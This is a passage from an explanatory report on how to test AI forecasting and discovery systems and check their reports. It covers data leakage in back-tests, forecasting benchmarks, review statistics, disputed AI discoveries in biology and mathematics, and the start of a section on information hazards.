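2. Collect documents from before that date and let the system search only those.
3. Write questions that somebody could have asked at the time and that anyone can now check.
4. Record the system's probabilities and score them against what happened.
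5. Score a simple rule on the same questions, such as always answering with the base rate.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) shows how the first three steps go wrong. Many testers skip the document collection and use an ordinary search engine with a date limit. But publishers update pages without changing the date, and old articles gain new comments and sidebars. A search for Nihon Hidankyo, the Japanese group that won the Nobel Peace Prize in October 2024, returned a page dated January 2024 that mentioned the prize.

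Even when old pages are dated correctly, today's search engines rank them using information from later years. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" in pages from before December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology. Similarly, a literature search that sorts old papers by their current number of citations would put the early CRISPR papers near the top of the results for 2010, mostly because of citations they received later. The tester can instead rank papers by the citations they had at the time, or use a simple keyword search, which doesn't take later importance into account.

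A model's training data can also include events after its stated knowledge cutoff, which is only approximate. GPT-4o's official cutoff was October 2023, and it normally responded that it had no knowledge of later events. When the researchers told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date of that month's meeting between Biden and Xi. They note that this could have been a guess, since the press was already discussing a visit in October. Developers may also add later material when they train a model on users' feedback, or put recent facts in the standing instructions that come with it. Only events after the model's release are safe to test on, provided that nobody has updated those instructions since. That leaves even less recent history than the cutoff does.

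A later training cutoff can help a model forecast even if the model doesn't know the outcomes. FutureSearch found no sign that Claude Opus 5 knew the answers to its test questions about spring 2026. But the model's training data ended closer to that period, so it knew more about what was in the news and could search more precisely. FutureSearch says it can't rule out that this knowledge helped. The cutoffs of the models it compares range from June 2025 to May 2026.

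The choice of questions can reveal answers as well. A back-test in 2026 might include the question "Will a fusion plant supply electricity to the grid before 2040?" The tester can score it in 2026 only if the answer is yes, so a model could answer correctly from the year of the test alone. Paleka and colleagues found this fault in at least 3.8 percent of the questions in one well-known dataset and at least 10 percent in another. The date questions in CUSP, the benchmark of scientific milestones, had a related problem. Testers can avoid the fault by including only questions that they could have scored by the test date whatever the outcome.

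Questions written afterwards from news reports are even worse, because their wording can reveal the answer. One dataset asked whether a recall of apple juice would grow to "133,500 cases", a number nobody would think of unless it had happened. To measure how much such wording reveals, Paleka and colleagues trained a small language model from 2021 on the questions alone. It got up to 80 percent right on questions with four options, where guessing gets 25 percent. On yes/no questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, it got only 55 and 59 percent right. Any tester can run this check, and if a weak, outdated model does well from the wording, a strong model's good score is little evidence that it can forecast.

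### Models that stop at a chosen year

Telling a current model to ignore everything after 1930 doesn't remove later information from it, so a more thorough solution is to train a new model only on old text. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes an AI without information about modern events as ideal for testing long-term forecasts, because the tester could ask about later decades and check the answers immediately.

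Several such models existed by 2026. The Zurich group that made the 1913 model also made versions with cutoffs in 1929, 1933, 1939 and 1946. Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford built a larger one, called talkie, from English text published before 1931. Finance researchers made ChronoGPT, a series with one model for each year from 1999 to 2024, to test stock-picking methods without using later news.

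All of these models are weak by current standards, partly because there is so little old text. The Zurich models were trained on about 80 billion tokens (words or parts of words), while Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on 36 trillion, 450 times as many. If the 1913 model fails to predict a discovery, the reason could be its small size, or that its training data included newspapers but few physics journals.

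Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested training a model on text up to 1911 and seeing whether it can arrive at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Success would be remarkable, and good evidence against the claim that models can only repeat their sources. But the tester would have to rule out several easier explanations:

- Some later text got in, for example through a book from 1905 that a library had scanned in a reprint with a modern preface.
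- A modern model wrote the example conversations that taught the old one to answer questions, and its knowledge came along with them.
- The tester's question gave away part of the answer. "Could gravity be a curvature of space and time?" contains most of the idea, and the bit-counting method in Priced Guidance could measure how much.
- The model produced thousands of theories and the tester, who knew the right one, picked it out.

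One success is also not enough to estimate how many false alarms the system would raise. In 1903 the French physicist René Blondlot announced a new kind of radiation, which he called N-rays. Over a hundred scientists published about 300 papers on it before the American physicist Robert Wood visited the laboratory in 1904 and secretly removed a prism that the experiment needed. Blondlot's team still reported seeing the rays. Testers should ask a model trained on text up to the start of 1904 about N-rays as well as radioactivity. If it rates both as equally promising, it has learned to recognise excitement among physicists rather than real discoveries.

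Old models are most useful for comparing methods, and Forethought proposes using them to compare ways of building scenarios. A tester can give the same 1930 model two sets of instructions, have it forecast a long list of technologies under each, including many that failed, and see which set works better. This doesn't test the current model that an agency would use, which might respond differently to the instructions, but it is the only test that provides fifty years of outcomes without a wait.

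### ForecastBench and the price in the prompt

The best-known prospective test is ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. It compares AI systems with superforecasters, people who have outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Half of its questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites such as Polymarket. Software uses databases to generate the other half, such as whether a share price will rise.

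In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best, from Cassi AI, was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. A test of whether it was as accurate as the superforecasters overall gave a p-value of 0.41. For systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the p-values were between 0.14 and 0.16. None of these differences is statistically significant, but that doesn't establish that the systems are as accurate as the superforecasters.

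The human forecasts date from 2024. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that AI systems keep improving while the human forecasts they are compared with stay the same. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in making this objection, but the Institute admits that the comparison becomes less reliable over time. The Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

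In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026) raises a more serious problem for anyone interested in candidate fields. For each market question, participants see the market's own price from ten days before forecasts were due, and they can copy it. On the benchmark's scale, where always answering 50 percent scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100, copying would score 70.9. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system 76.6, but three-quarters of the entries on the leaderboard did no better than copying would.

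Dominus also tested 527 entries individually and found that 442 did significantly worse than the market, while none did significantly better after a correction for running so many tests. The calculation uses the market price on the day forecasts were due, which was more accurate than the price in the question set. The result is therefore slightly less bad than the essay suggests when it describes the entries as losing to the price they were shown.

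The Institute also runs its own simple models with and without the market price. They scored 68.1 with it and 51.5 without it, the latter barely better than always answering 50 percent. The second score is more relevant here because a candidate field has no market price, but it probably understates how well systems that can do research would perform. In Bench to the Future 2, which used questions written by software and provided no market prices, all four commercial agents clearly beat the base rate.

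### Metaculus and the first win by an AI

Metaculus runs a separate series of prospective tests. Metaculus (2026) describes the series, FutureEval, as a leaderboard of AI models, tournaments between forecasting bots and a comparison with its Pro Forecasters, whom it selects for their records. Every season a team of ten Pros answers some of the same questions as the best bots. According to Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, the bots have nearly caught up:

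| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros | Did the Pros win significantly? |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | no |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | no |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | no |

The score is logarithmic, so a ten-point difference on a yes/no question means roughly that one side gave the actual outcome a probability of 55 percent and the other gave it 50. The p-value for the summer was 0.935, which implies a margin of error of about six points, so either side could really have been ahead. Four of the ten individual Pros still beat every bot, and Pros took six of the top ten places.

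The bot team consisted of the ten best bots. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.1, so an agency that buys an average forecasting bot shouldn't expect the results in the table.

On 5 September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and bots also came second and fifth. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that the winner was Jeffrey Liang's bot, which he built in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. It beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

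The article notes that the human entrants were not necessarily the world's best. The scoring rewarded those who were closest to the truth for longest, which also favours software that can revise its forecasts at any hour. *Tetlock Among the Machines*, written by a forecaster who works with one of the AI firms, compares such results to exhibition matches.

A contest with hundreds of entrants also rewards gambling. Paleka and colleagues show this with coin flips, and the same applies to technologies. Suppose two-thirds of a list of candidate fields will succeed if AI speeds up laboratory work and one-third if it doesn't, and both possibilities are equally likely. An honest forecaster answers 50 percent for every field and gets a Brier score of 0.25 either way (lower is better). A gambler assumes the speed-up and answers 67 percent, which scores 0.22 if the assumption is right and 0.33 if it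 is wrong. The gambler does worse on average but beats the honest forecaster half the time. If somebody else gambles on the opposite assumption, the honest forecaster never wins. A buyer should therefore ask for results from several separate periods in which different assumptions were correct.

### What the contests leave out

The Metaculus Cup had questions about data-centre restrictions in American states, the spread of a hantavirus outbreak and the price of oil, all over about four months. ForecastBench is even further from technology foresight. In an early pool of 6,402 questions, about half came from a database of armed conflicts and followed one of two templates. One of these asked whether a country would have more events of some kind in the coming month than its recent average. Only 259 questions, or 4 percent, concerned science and technology. One template comes close to the subject,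 asking whether Wikipedia will list a vaccine for a particular disease by a given date. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* adds that the questions with known answers lean towards the shortest horizons.

*The AI Forecasting Agenda* lists several kinds of forecast that nobody has tested properly, and reports on candidate fields need nearly all of them. Conditional forecasts matter most, because a technology has strategic consequences only if it works. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts there expected gradual improvement and were working on a new test.

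Causal forecasts are harder still. Suppose countries that build submarine sensors are more likely to fight a war. The sensors may cause wars, or countries that expect a war may build sensors. A real-world test would need the same history twice, once with the sensors and once without. The Institute is therefore using Freeciv, a computer game about building civilisations, where researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens. This should at least show whether AI systems can distinguish questions about what causes an outcome from questions about what predicts it.

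Human and AI forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI's progress, and in summer 2026 they gave only a 5 percent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous mathematical problems, that year. The usual method of starting from a base rate and adjusting slightly may fail when a field is changing quickly. That would make forecasts of new fields less reliable, although one run of related mistakes isn't enough to establish a general rule.

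### Letting software write the questions

An agency could fill these gaps with its own questions, but it would need many, and they are tedious to write. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to write forecasting questions. The agents read 2,500 texts, mainly news articles, and drafted 14,073 questions about the last months of 2025. Other agents looked for questions that were ambiguous or trivial, or whose answers nobody would be able to look up. Only 1,499 questions remained after these checks and the removal of duplicates.

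In January 2026 three copies of an agent looked up the answers, and a fourth agent, using a different model, stepped in when they disagreed. An expert then checked 100 of the questions by hand:

- Three should have been cancelled, because the promised data didn't exist or never came out. The software had noticed only one of them.
- Two had the wrong answer, one in each direction.

With a small allowance for chance, the researchers estimate that 3.9 percent of the questions need cancelling and that the software gets 4.9 percent of the answers wrong, counting questions it should have cancelled but didn't. The sample was small, so the true rates could be about twice as high. Metaculus, where people write the questions, has cancelled about 8 percent of its questions.

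A separate group of experts judged the questions less favorably. They accepted 75 percent of the 149 they read, called 17 percent trivial or uninteresting, and rejected 8 percent as ambiguous or otherwise flawed. These questions had already passed filters meant to keep only the best, so it would be sensible to have a person read them as well.

These error rates are tolerable when 29 percent of the answers are yes, as here, but they would do much more damage to a test of candidate fields. Suppose 50 of 1,000 fields succeed and the software misclassifies 2 percent of the successes and 2 percent of the failures. It would miss one real success and record 19 failures as successes, so 19 of its 68 recorded successes, or 28 percent, would be false. The quickest fix is to have a person check all 68, which would take about two working days at the 13 minutes per question that the expert needed.

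Few of the questions are about new technology, which is also a problem. Bosse and colleagues sorted their questions into 12 topics, and the closest to new technology was commercial space launches, with 3.9 percent of the questions. This is because the software started with the news. An agency could instead give the same software its own reports on candidate fields.

### How many questions a test needs

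A single outcome says very little about a forecaster. To compare two systems, the tester has both answer the same questions and calculates the difference between their Brier scores on each. The number of independent questions needed is

n = (z × s / d)²

where d is the average difference the tester wants to detect, s is the standard deviation of the differences and z depends on how certain the tester wants to be. Suppose d is 0.01 and s is 0.15. At the usual 95 percent level z is 1.96, which gives (1.96 × 15)² = 864 questions.

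That is still too few questions for a reliable test. If the true difference is exactly 0.01, the tester will miss it about half the time because the measured difference will fall below the threshold. Detecting it 80 percent of the time requires z = 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80, and therefore 42² = 1,764 questions. A test with only 100 questions can reliably detect a difference of about 0.04, which is enough to tell a good system from a bad one but not to tell two good systems apart.

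The questions also have to be independent, and they rarely are. Bosse and colleagues' set has 121 questions on diplomacy over the war in Gaza, and one ceasefire could settle many of them. If questions come in groups of ten and the differences within a group have a correlation of 0.2, the tester needs 2.8 times as many questions (1 + 9 × 0.2), or about 4,900.

Testing many versions of a system on the same questions can also make one look better by luck. Forecasting start-ups do this kind of testing routinely, because they can wipe a bot's memory and run it again with new instructions. If a developer tries 20 versions that are exactly as good as the original, each on 864 questions, the luckiest will typically score about 0.01 better. The developer should therefore set aside some questions and use them only once, to test the final version. A buyer should ask whether the developer did this.

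### When the outcome is decades away

In the opening section's example, the system that singled out ten of 100 candidate fields had a Brier score 0.0225 better than the one that gave every field a 5 percent probability. By the same formula, a tester would need about 370 candidate fields to detect that difference with 80 percent reliability, and would need to wait ten years for the results, long after the system had become obsolete.

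*The AI Superforecasters Are Here* gives a real example of such a forecast. A philanthropic project aims to end respiratory infections like the common cold. FutureSearch's forecasting system took five minutes to estimate a 7 percent chance that American infections would halve by 2040. Its reasons were that over 200 viruses cause colds, that a product is at least five to seven years away under the project's own plan, and that many people wouldn't bother with a daily nasal spray. The answer is sensible, but nobody can score it yet, so for now testers have to rely on substitutes.

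*Near-term indicators* are events that should happen soon if a field is progressing toward its goal. For the cold project, the tester could ask whether a large clinical trial will start by 2030 and whether a regulator will agree on how to measure success. Eight such questions for each of 50 fields would give 400 results within a few years. Testers could at least use these results to identify a system that is wrong about how drugs get approved.

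Some evidence suggests that skill over short periods carries over to longer ones. Barbara Mellers and colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters could distinguish what would and wouldn't happen 300 days ahead as well as ordinary forecasters could at 60 days, though 300 days is much less than a decade.

A track record on near-term questions can fail to show whose long-term forecasts to trust. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute had 169 superforecasters and subject experts forecast dangers from AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* later scored the 38 near-term questions that had been settled by mid-2025 and found the two groups equally accurate overall. But the superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 had been 1 percent, while the experts' had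 been 6 percent. The near-term results gave no reason to prefer either estimate.

*Consistency checks* don't require any outcome, so a tester can apply them to forecasts for 2060 today. They look for answers that can't all be right:

- If a system gives a field a 30 percent chance of arriving by 2035 and, in a separate session, 20 percent by 2040, at least one answer is wrong by five percentage points or more.
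- If it gives a 40 percent chance that the submarine sensors will work and a 50 percent chance that they will start an arms race if they do, the chance of both has to be 20 percent.
- A quarter fewer colds has to be at least as likely as half as many.

In 2024 Paleka and a different group of colleagues scored such violations by how much a bettor could be certain to win by betting against the contradictory answers. Models with better consistency scores also tended to have better Brier scores on questions with known outcomes, so the checks are useful for comparing systems, and they take very few resources to run. But failing them is much more informative than passing. A system that gives every field 10 percent by 2035 and 15 percent by 2040 passes all of them, even if its answers reflect no information about the fields. A developer could also add a step that adjusts the answers until they fit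 together, which would improve the consistency score far more than the forecasts.

*Agreement with experts* is the weakest of the three. A model's training data usually includes what the experts wrote, so agreement may only show that the model is repeating them. The experts may also be wrong, and in the tournament their knowledge of the subject didn't make them more accurate than the superforecasters. A candidate field may have no experts yet, only people from neighbouring fields with reasons to like or dislike it. A system that always agreed with experts would also be pointless, since the agency could ask them directly.

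Disagreement between the system and specialists is more useful than agreement. If the system gives a field a 40 percent chance of existing in 2045 and specialists give it 5 percent, the tester can ask both what they expect to see within two years and write questions on the points where their answers differ. The outcomes won't settle whether the field will exist in 2045, but over many such disputes they would show how often the system was right when it contradicted specialists.

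## Checking a single report before acting on it

A track record shows how often a system is right, but an official deciding whether to act on one report needs to know whether the candidate field it describes is real. When few proposed fields work, most of the reports an official receives can be wrong even if the system has a good record. Somebody has to check each report, and how long that takes depends largely on how the report is written.

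### What a usable report contains

The table shows the parts a reviewer needs, using the submarine sensors from the earlier example and invented probabilities.

| Part | Too vague to check | Usable |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Quantum sensors could transform undersea warfare. | By 2036 a magnetic sensor on the seabed will detect a submerged submarine 10 km away (15% likely). |
| Mechanism | Quantum effects give extreme sensitivity. | A steel hull distorts the Earth's magnetic field, and the sensor measures the distortion. |
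| Nearest earlier work | This is a new approach. | Aircraft have carried magnetic submarine detectors since the Second World War, with a range of about 1 km. |
| Strongest evidence against | Technical challenges remain. | The distortion weakens with the cube of distance. At 10 km it is 1,000 times weaker than at 1 km, and natural changes in the field may hide it. |
| Dated signs | Watch for progress in this area. | A trial at sea reaches 3 km by the end of 2029. If none does, the 15% falls to 4%. |
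| Consequences | This would destabilise nuclear deterrence. | If a navy can track another country's missile submarines continuously, and that country finds no affordable countermeasure within five years, there is a 30% chance that it puts its missiles on higher alert. |

Reviewers couldn't show that any entry in the middle column was false, but they can recalculate the figures in the right-hand column. For example, the fall from 15 to 4 percent assumes that a technology that will work has an 80 percent chance of passing the 3 km trial in time, and that one that won't work has a 10 percent chance. A reviewer who disagrees with the result can say which figure is wrong.

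The report should also record how the system produced it. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that a panel of mathematicians urged AI companies to disclose the model, prompts and computing power behind each result. For a candidate field, the reader also needs to know how many others the system considered, because the best of 1,000 guesses will look good even if all of them are wrong.

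### Sources first, consequences last

Reviewers should check the sources first, then the novelty, the technical claim and the consequences. This order puts the cheapest checks first. Suppose the four checks cost $100, $1,000, $5,000 and $10,000, and each eliminates half the reports that reach it. Reviewing a report would then cost $3,100 on average, compared with about $12,800 in the reverse order.

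The reviewer opens the sources for the few claims the conclusion depends on and checks that each one exists, supports the claim and has not been retracted. Five papers that analyse the same measurements from one laboratory count as one source.

### Novelty and the dispute over Anthropic's enzymes

Novelty is easy to get wrong because databases record only what somebody has entered. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten "previously unsolved" problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The website that lists these problems marks one as open if its owner, Thomas Bloom, doesn't know of a solution (The Decoder, *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*). GPT-5 had found existing papers that Bloom had missed. That was useful work, but checking with Bloom first would have prevented the announcement.

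On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that its Claude model had discovered a new enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, about 950 agents searched a database of DNA sequences for 21 hours. They found more than 200,000 genes for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, and selected 20 for closer study. Beside one of these genes, an agent found short, repeating pieces of DNA and a gene for an unknown protein. The company named the system ART and suggested that it might lead to a new way of editing genes, because CRISPR has similar repeats.

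Days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his group had been studying the same system for four years. They had not published, but they had regularly used Anthropic's models to write code and draft manuscripts, sharing key findings in the process. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* reports his concern that Anthropic had trained later models on this material. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts and that its biologists had no access to them. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* notes that there is no established evidence that the company used Mestre's work. It adds that Anthropic acknowledges earlier research on the enzyme and claims only to have recognised the pattern beside it.

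For somebody deciding whether to act, the independence of the two findings matters more than who deserves the credit. If the Copenhagen group found the same pattern separately, the pattern is more likely to be real, and at least one other team has a head start. But if Claude somehow absorbed the group's findings, their agreement adds no evidence that the pattern is real.

An outsider could test whether Claude needed Mestre's notes by giving another developer's model the same database and instructions. If that model also picked out the pattern, Claude would not have needed the notes, though it might still have used them. The test requires the exact prompts, which The Irish Times says Anthropic's researchers did not describe.

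A literature search could not have found the Copenhagen work. Reviewers can look through conference programmes, doctoral projects and grant databases, but the best method is probably to ask three or four specialists to name the people who would be least surprised by the claim, and then call those people.

The dispute also distracted from how little anyone knows about ART. In Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota calls the results very interesting but points out they don't demonstrate gene editing. Anthropic has not determined what the system does, though it says early experiments suggest people could program it.

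These stages can be years apart, as they were for CRISPR. Japanese researchers noticed its repeats in 1987. Others confirmed the repeats' role in bacterial defence in 2007 and worked out how to program the system in 2012. Regulators approved the first CRISPR therapy in 2023. ART may develop faster because biologists now know what to test, but one famous success doesn't show how often such patterns prove useful. Shares in gene-editing companies nevertheless fell shortly after the announcement.

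### What a machine-checked proof covers

Mathematics offers the strictest check of a technical claim. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts that an unreleased model had written on 372 problems. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42 percent of the main results came with a proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Somebody writes the statement and the proof in Lean, and a program checks that every step follows from the axioms or earlier results, so a reader doesn't have to trust the author's reasoning.

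The reader still has to trust that the formal statement matches the original problem. In Lean, dividing by zero gives zero by convention, and subtraction on the counting numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 = 0. A careless translation can therefore turn a hard problem into an easy one, and Lean will accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem. Four days after the release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) wrote in *On mass-produced math* that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. They were less worried about the most celebrated result, on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, because its statement is nine lines long and uses the standard library's definition of the function.

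The other manuscripts need human readers. OpenAI withdrew three of them within a day of releasing them and revised 14 more. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error invalidated an argument in one of the withdrawn manuscripts and a construction that the other two relied on. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to prove correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

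Errors spread because the results depend on one another. One manuscript claims that no algorithm can determine which equations of a certain kind have solutions in fractions, and Leech and colleagues point out that its proof uses two other unconfirmed results from the same release. If each of the three arguments independently has a 90 percent chance of being right, the proof has a 73 percent chance of being right. Reports on candidate fields have the same weakness when they cite other reports by the same system. A list of what each claim depends on lets a reviewer start with the claim that the most others depend on.

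The number of attempts matters here too. The model tried about 4,000 problems, so its claimed solutions cover about 9 percent of them. If each failure produced a faulty proof and the company's own checks missed 2 percent of those, about 70 of the published results would be false. Sutherland wants OpenAI to also publish the problems the model failed to solve, which would help others estimate how many of the published results are false.

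Experts' time to read proofs is now the scarce resource. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that a result took ChatGPT Pro about three hours of thinking on average, far less time than an expert needs to check a long proof. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his specialty and found seven relevant and only one with a Lean proof. In the same article, Alex Townsend of Cornell argues that OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first.

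The company had done roughly that in August, when it released solutions to ten old problems. Quartz reported that the Lean proofs had no skipped steps. An agency with a backlog of reports could follow the same policy and send reviewers the ones with checkable claims first. It could also copy how the October release handles corrections. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI keeps earlier versions public when it corrects a manuscript, so anyone can see what changed.

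### The nearest thing to a proof in strategy

Software can partly check whether the conclusion of a strategic argument follows from its premises, which is all that Lean establishes for a proof. It cannot verify a premise such as that a frightened government will put its missiles on higher alert. The analyst lists the argument's premises, gives each a probability and adds the formula that combines them. A program can then confirm that the arithmetic is right, that no two probabilities contradict each other and that the conclusion depends on nothing outside the list. A reader who thinks a countermeasure is more likely can change that probability and see how the result changes.

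The premises still need evidence from the world, so the report needs signs that can be checked by a given date. In strategy, too, a precise statement can fail to capture the plain claim it stands for. "A navy buys 50 sensors by 2032" is easy to check, but the navy could buy the sensors and never get them to work. Someone other than the author should compare each precise statement with the plain claim, preferably before the outcome is known.

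Reviewers can also look for counterexamples, which make up 78 of the 372 results in the OpenAI release according to Leech and colleagues. One counterexample refutes a general claim, and checking it is often much easier than checking a long proof. Strategic arguments also contain general claims, such as "the other country finds no affordable countermeasure," which is false if a single cheap decoy works. An agency could give a few engineers a month to build one, with a bonus if they succeed. A decoy that fooled the sensor in a test tank would settle the point better than ten reviewers' judgment that the claim is plausible. If the engineers failed, that would be weaker evidence that the claim is true, because the threatened country would keep trying for years.

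### What one approval is worth

Most reviews will rely on judgement, and reviewers make mistakes. Suppose a system proposes 1,000 candidate fields, of which 10 are sound. A careful reviewer approves 80 percent of the sound ones and 5 percent of the rest. The reviewer therefore approves 8 sound candidates and about 50 unsound ones (990 × 0.05 = 49.5), so only 14 percent of the approved candidates are sound.

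| | Sound | Unsound | Share sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any review | 10 | 990 | 1% |
| After one review | 8 | 49.5 | 14% |
| After a second, independent review | 6.4 | 2.5 | 72% |
| After a second review that approves 30% of the first reviewer's false approvals | 6.4 | 14.9 | 30% |
| After a second review that repeats the first exactly | 8 | 49.5 | 14% |

The calculation is simpler with odds. Each independent review multiplies the odds that a candidate is sound by 0.80 / 0.05 = 16, so odds of 1:99 become 16:99 after one review and 256:99 after two. The result depends heavily on the starting odds. If only one candidate in 1,000 is sound, the share of sound candidates is under 2 percent after one review and about 20 percent after two.

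The agency can't tell from the number of approvals how many candidates are sound. The reviewer would approve about 50 candidates if none were sound and 57 or 58 if ten were, and chance alone moves the count by about seven in either direction.

Two reviewers are independent only if they make different mistakes. The second should come from a different specialty, look up sources separately, and not see the first one's verdict. Two copies of one model with different instructions will probably share many errors. The agency can test for this by giving both reviewers 100 reports that it knows to be unsound. If each approves five and their errors are unrelated, the chance that both approve any given unsound report is 5 percent of 5 percent, or one in 400. If both approve the same two or three of the 100, the 72 percent estimate is far too optimistic.

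### Can a model be one of the reviewers?

A model's review costs a few dollars, so replacing one of the human reviews with it would be convenient. The Unjournal's *Benchmarking AI Research Evaluation* compares model and human reviews. The Unjournal pays experts to evaluate research in economics and policy, and in a pilot it had GPT-5.2 Pro rate 55 papers that at least two experts had already assessed. The model's ratings correlated with the experts' at about 0.4 to 0.6, depending on what they were rating.

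If both sets of ratings follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.5 means that a paper in the experts' top half has a two-in-three chance of being in the model's top half, compared with one in two by guessing. The model is therefore some help in sorting a large pile, but its approval of a single report is only weak evidence of what experts would think.

Experts disagree with one another too. In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, had two committees review the same 166 papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of them, and each rejected more than half of what the other accepted. A model that agreed perfectly with one expert would also reproduce that expert's mistakes, so The Unjournal's correlation needs to be compared with the correlation between two experts on the same papers.

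Individual criticisms are more informative than ratings. For a study of forest regrowth, the model's review matched 88 percent of the experts' main criticisms, by GPT-5 Pro's own comparison. But the experts placed the paper at the 50th percentile and the model placed it at the 87th. The experts had noticed that the training data included information from the forecast period, which can make a forecast look much better than it is. The model's closest criticisms were about whether the results would apply elsewhere, but GPT-5 Pro still counted this as a 75 percent match.

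In another case, an expert found a unit conversion error, while the model's review criticized the wording of a question, a problem the authors had already admitted. GPT-5 Pro still rated the agreement at 90 percent, so comparisons by software can make model reviews look better than they are. The same doubt applies to a larger 2023 study by Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford, which also used software to match comments. It found that GPT-4's comments on papers from Nature journals overlapped with a human reviewer's about as much as two human reviewers' comments overlapped with each other.

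The Unjournal calls its results very preliminary and presents them in a grant proposal for a larger study. It currently spends about $1,700 on a pair of expert evaluations and thinks reliable models could reduce this to about $400. For now, the pilot suggests using the model to look for errors in method, which it seemed to catch more often than errors that require knowledge of the subject. This is consistent with Kirgis and colleagues' observation that automated reviewers caught many of the flaws in the AI agents' papers.

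A model judge's verdicts also depend on what it is told to reward. In the economics tournament that Zampa studied, the judge's instructions favour questions that challenge conventional wisdom. Using such an instruction to judge candidate fields could be risky, because a false claim can challenge conventional wisdom just as well as a true one.

### Monitor, test or commit

A 14 percent chance is too low to justify a programme but high enough to justify monitoring, which is the cheapest response. Monitoring means checking once or twice a year whether the signs listed in the report have appeared by their expected dates. This would cost $2,000 a year for each candidate, or about $115,000 for all the approved ones.

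An experiment costs more and can settle the matter. It pays if

chance that the candidate is sound × value of knowing early > cost of the study

The value of knowing early is what the agency gains by learning now what everyone will know later. This is usually much less than the value of the field itself. For a decisive study that costs $200,000, the thresholds are:

| Stage | Chance that the candidate is sound | The study pays if early knowledge is worth more than |
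|---|---|---|
| No review | 1% | $20 million |
| One review | 14% | $1.4 million |
| Two independent reviews | 72% | $280,000 |

If the study would miss one sound candidate in five, the $1.4 million rises to $1.8 million.

The second review, done before paying for a study, rejects 1.6 of the 8 remaining sound candidates. The candidates it rejects still have a 3.3 percent chance of being sound, so studying them is worthwhile if early knowledge is worth more than about $6 million. In that case, the agency should use the second review to decide which candidates to study first rather than to discard the others.

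The ART enzyme system warrants cheap experiments for now. A biologist can test whether it cuts DNA at a chosen place without settling who discovered it. Until someone has run that test, there is little reason to reorganise a gene therapy programme around it.

Committing to a programme requires much more confidence. Suppose the programme costs $50 million and would be worth $150 million if the field is sound. If the chance that the field is sound is 14 percent, the expected return is about $21 million, well below the cost. At 72 percent it is $108 million, but there is still a 28 percent chance of wasting the $50 million, an expected loss of about $14 million. Doing the $200,000 study first is worthwhile unless the delay would cost nearly $14 million.

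Waiting for proof sometimes means acting too late, as Frisch and Peierls argued about a German bomb. A funder who can't wait can pay in stages, releasing each payment when a sign the report predicted appears by the date it gave.

Staged payments limit only the financial loss. If a government announces a crash programme for submarine sensors, its rivals may start their own, and they may not stop if the first government's experiment fails.

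## Deciding who may see the results

A leaked report on a candidate field can start a race just as an announced programme can, and the more accurate the report, the more it helps rivals. The agency that commissions such a report therefore has to decide who may read it, preferably before the AI system writes it.

### Details, ideas and attention

Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defines an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information, or from the possibility that it will spread, when it could cause harm or help somebody cause it. Three of his categories matter most here:

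- A *data hazard* comes from specific details, such as the blueprint of a weapon.
- An *idea hazard* comes from a general idea without the details. A capable team may need nothing more, and the news that somebody has succeeded can be enough to make others try.
- An *attention hazard* comes from pointing to something already public. Attackers have countless options, so a list of the best ones saves them a long search.

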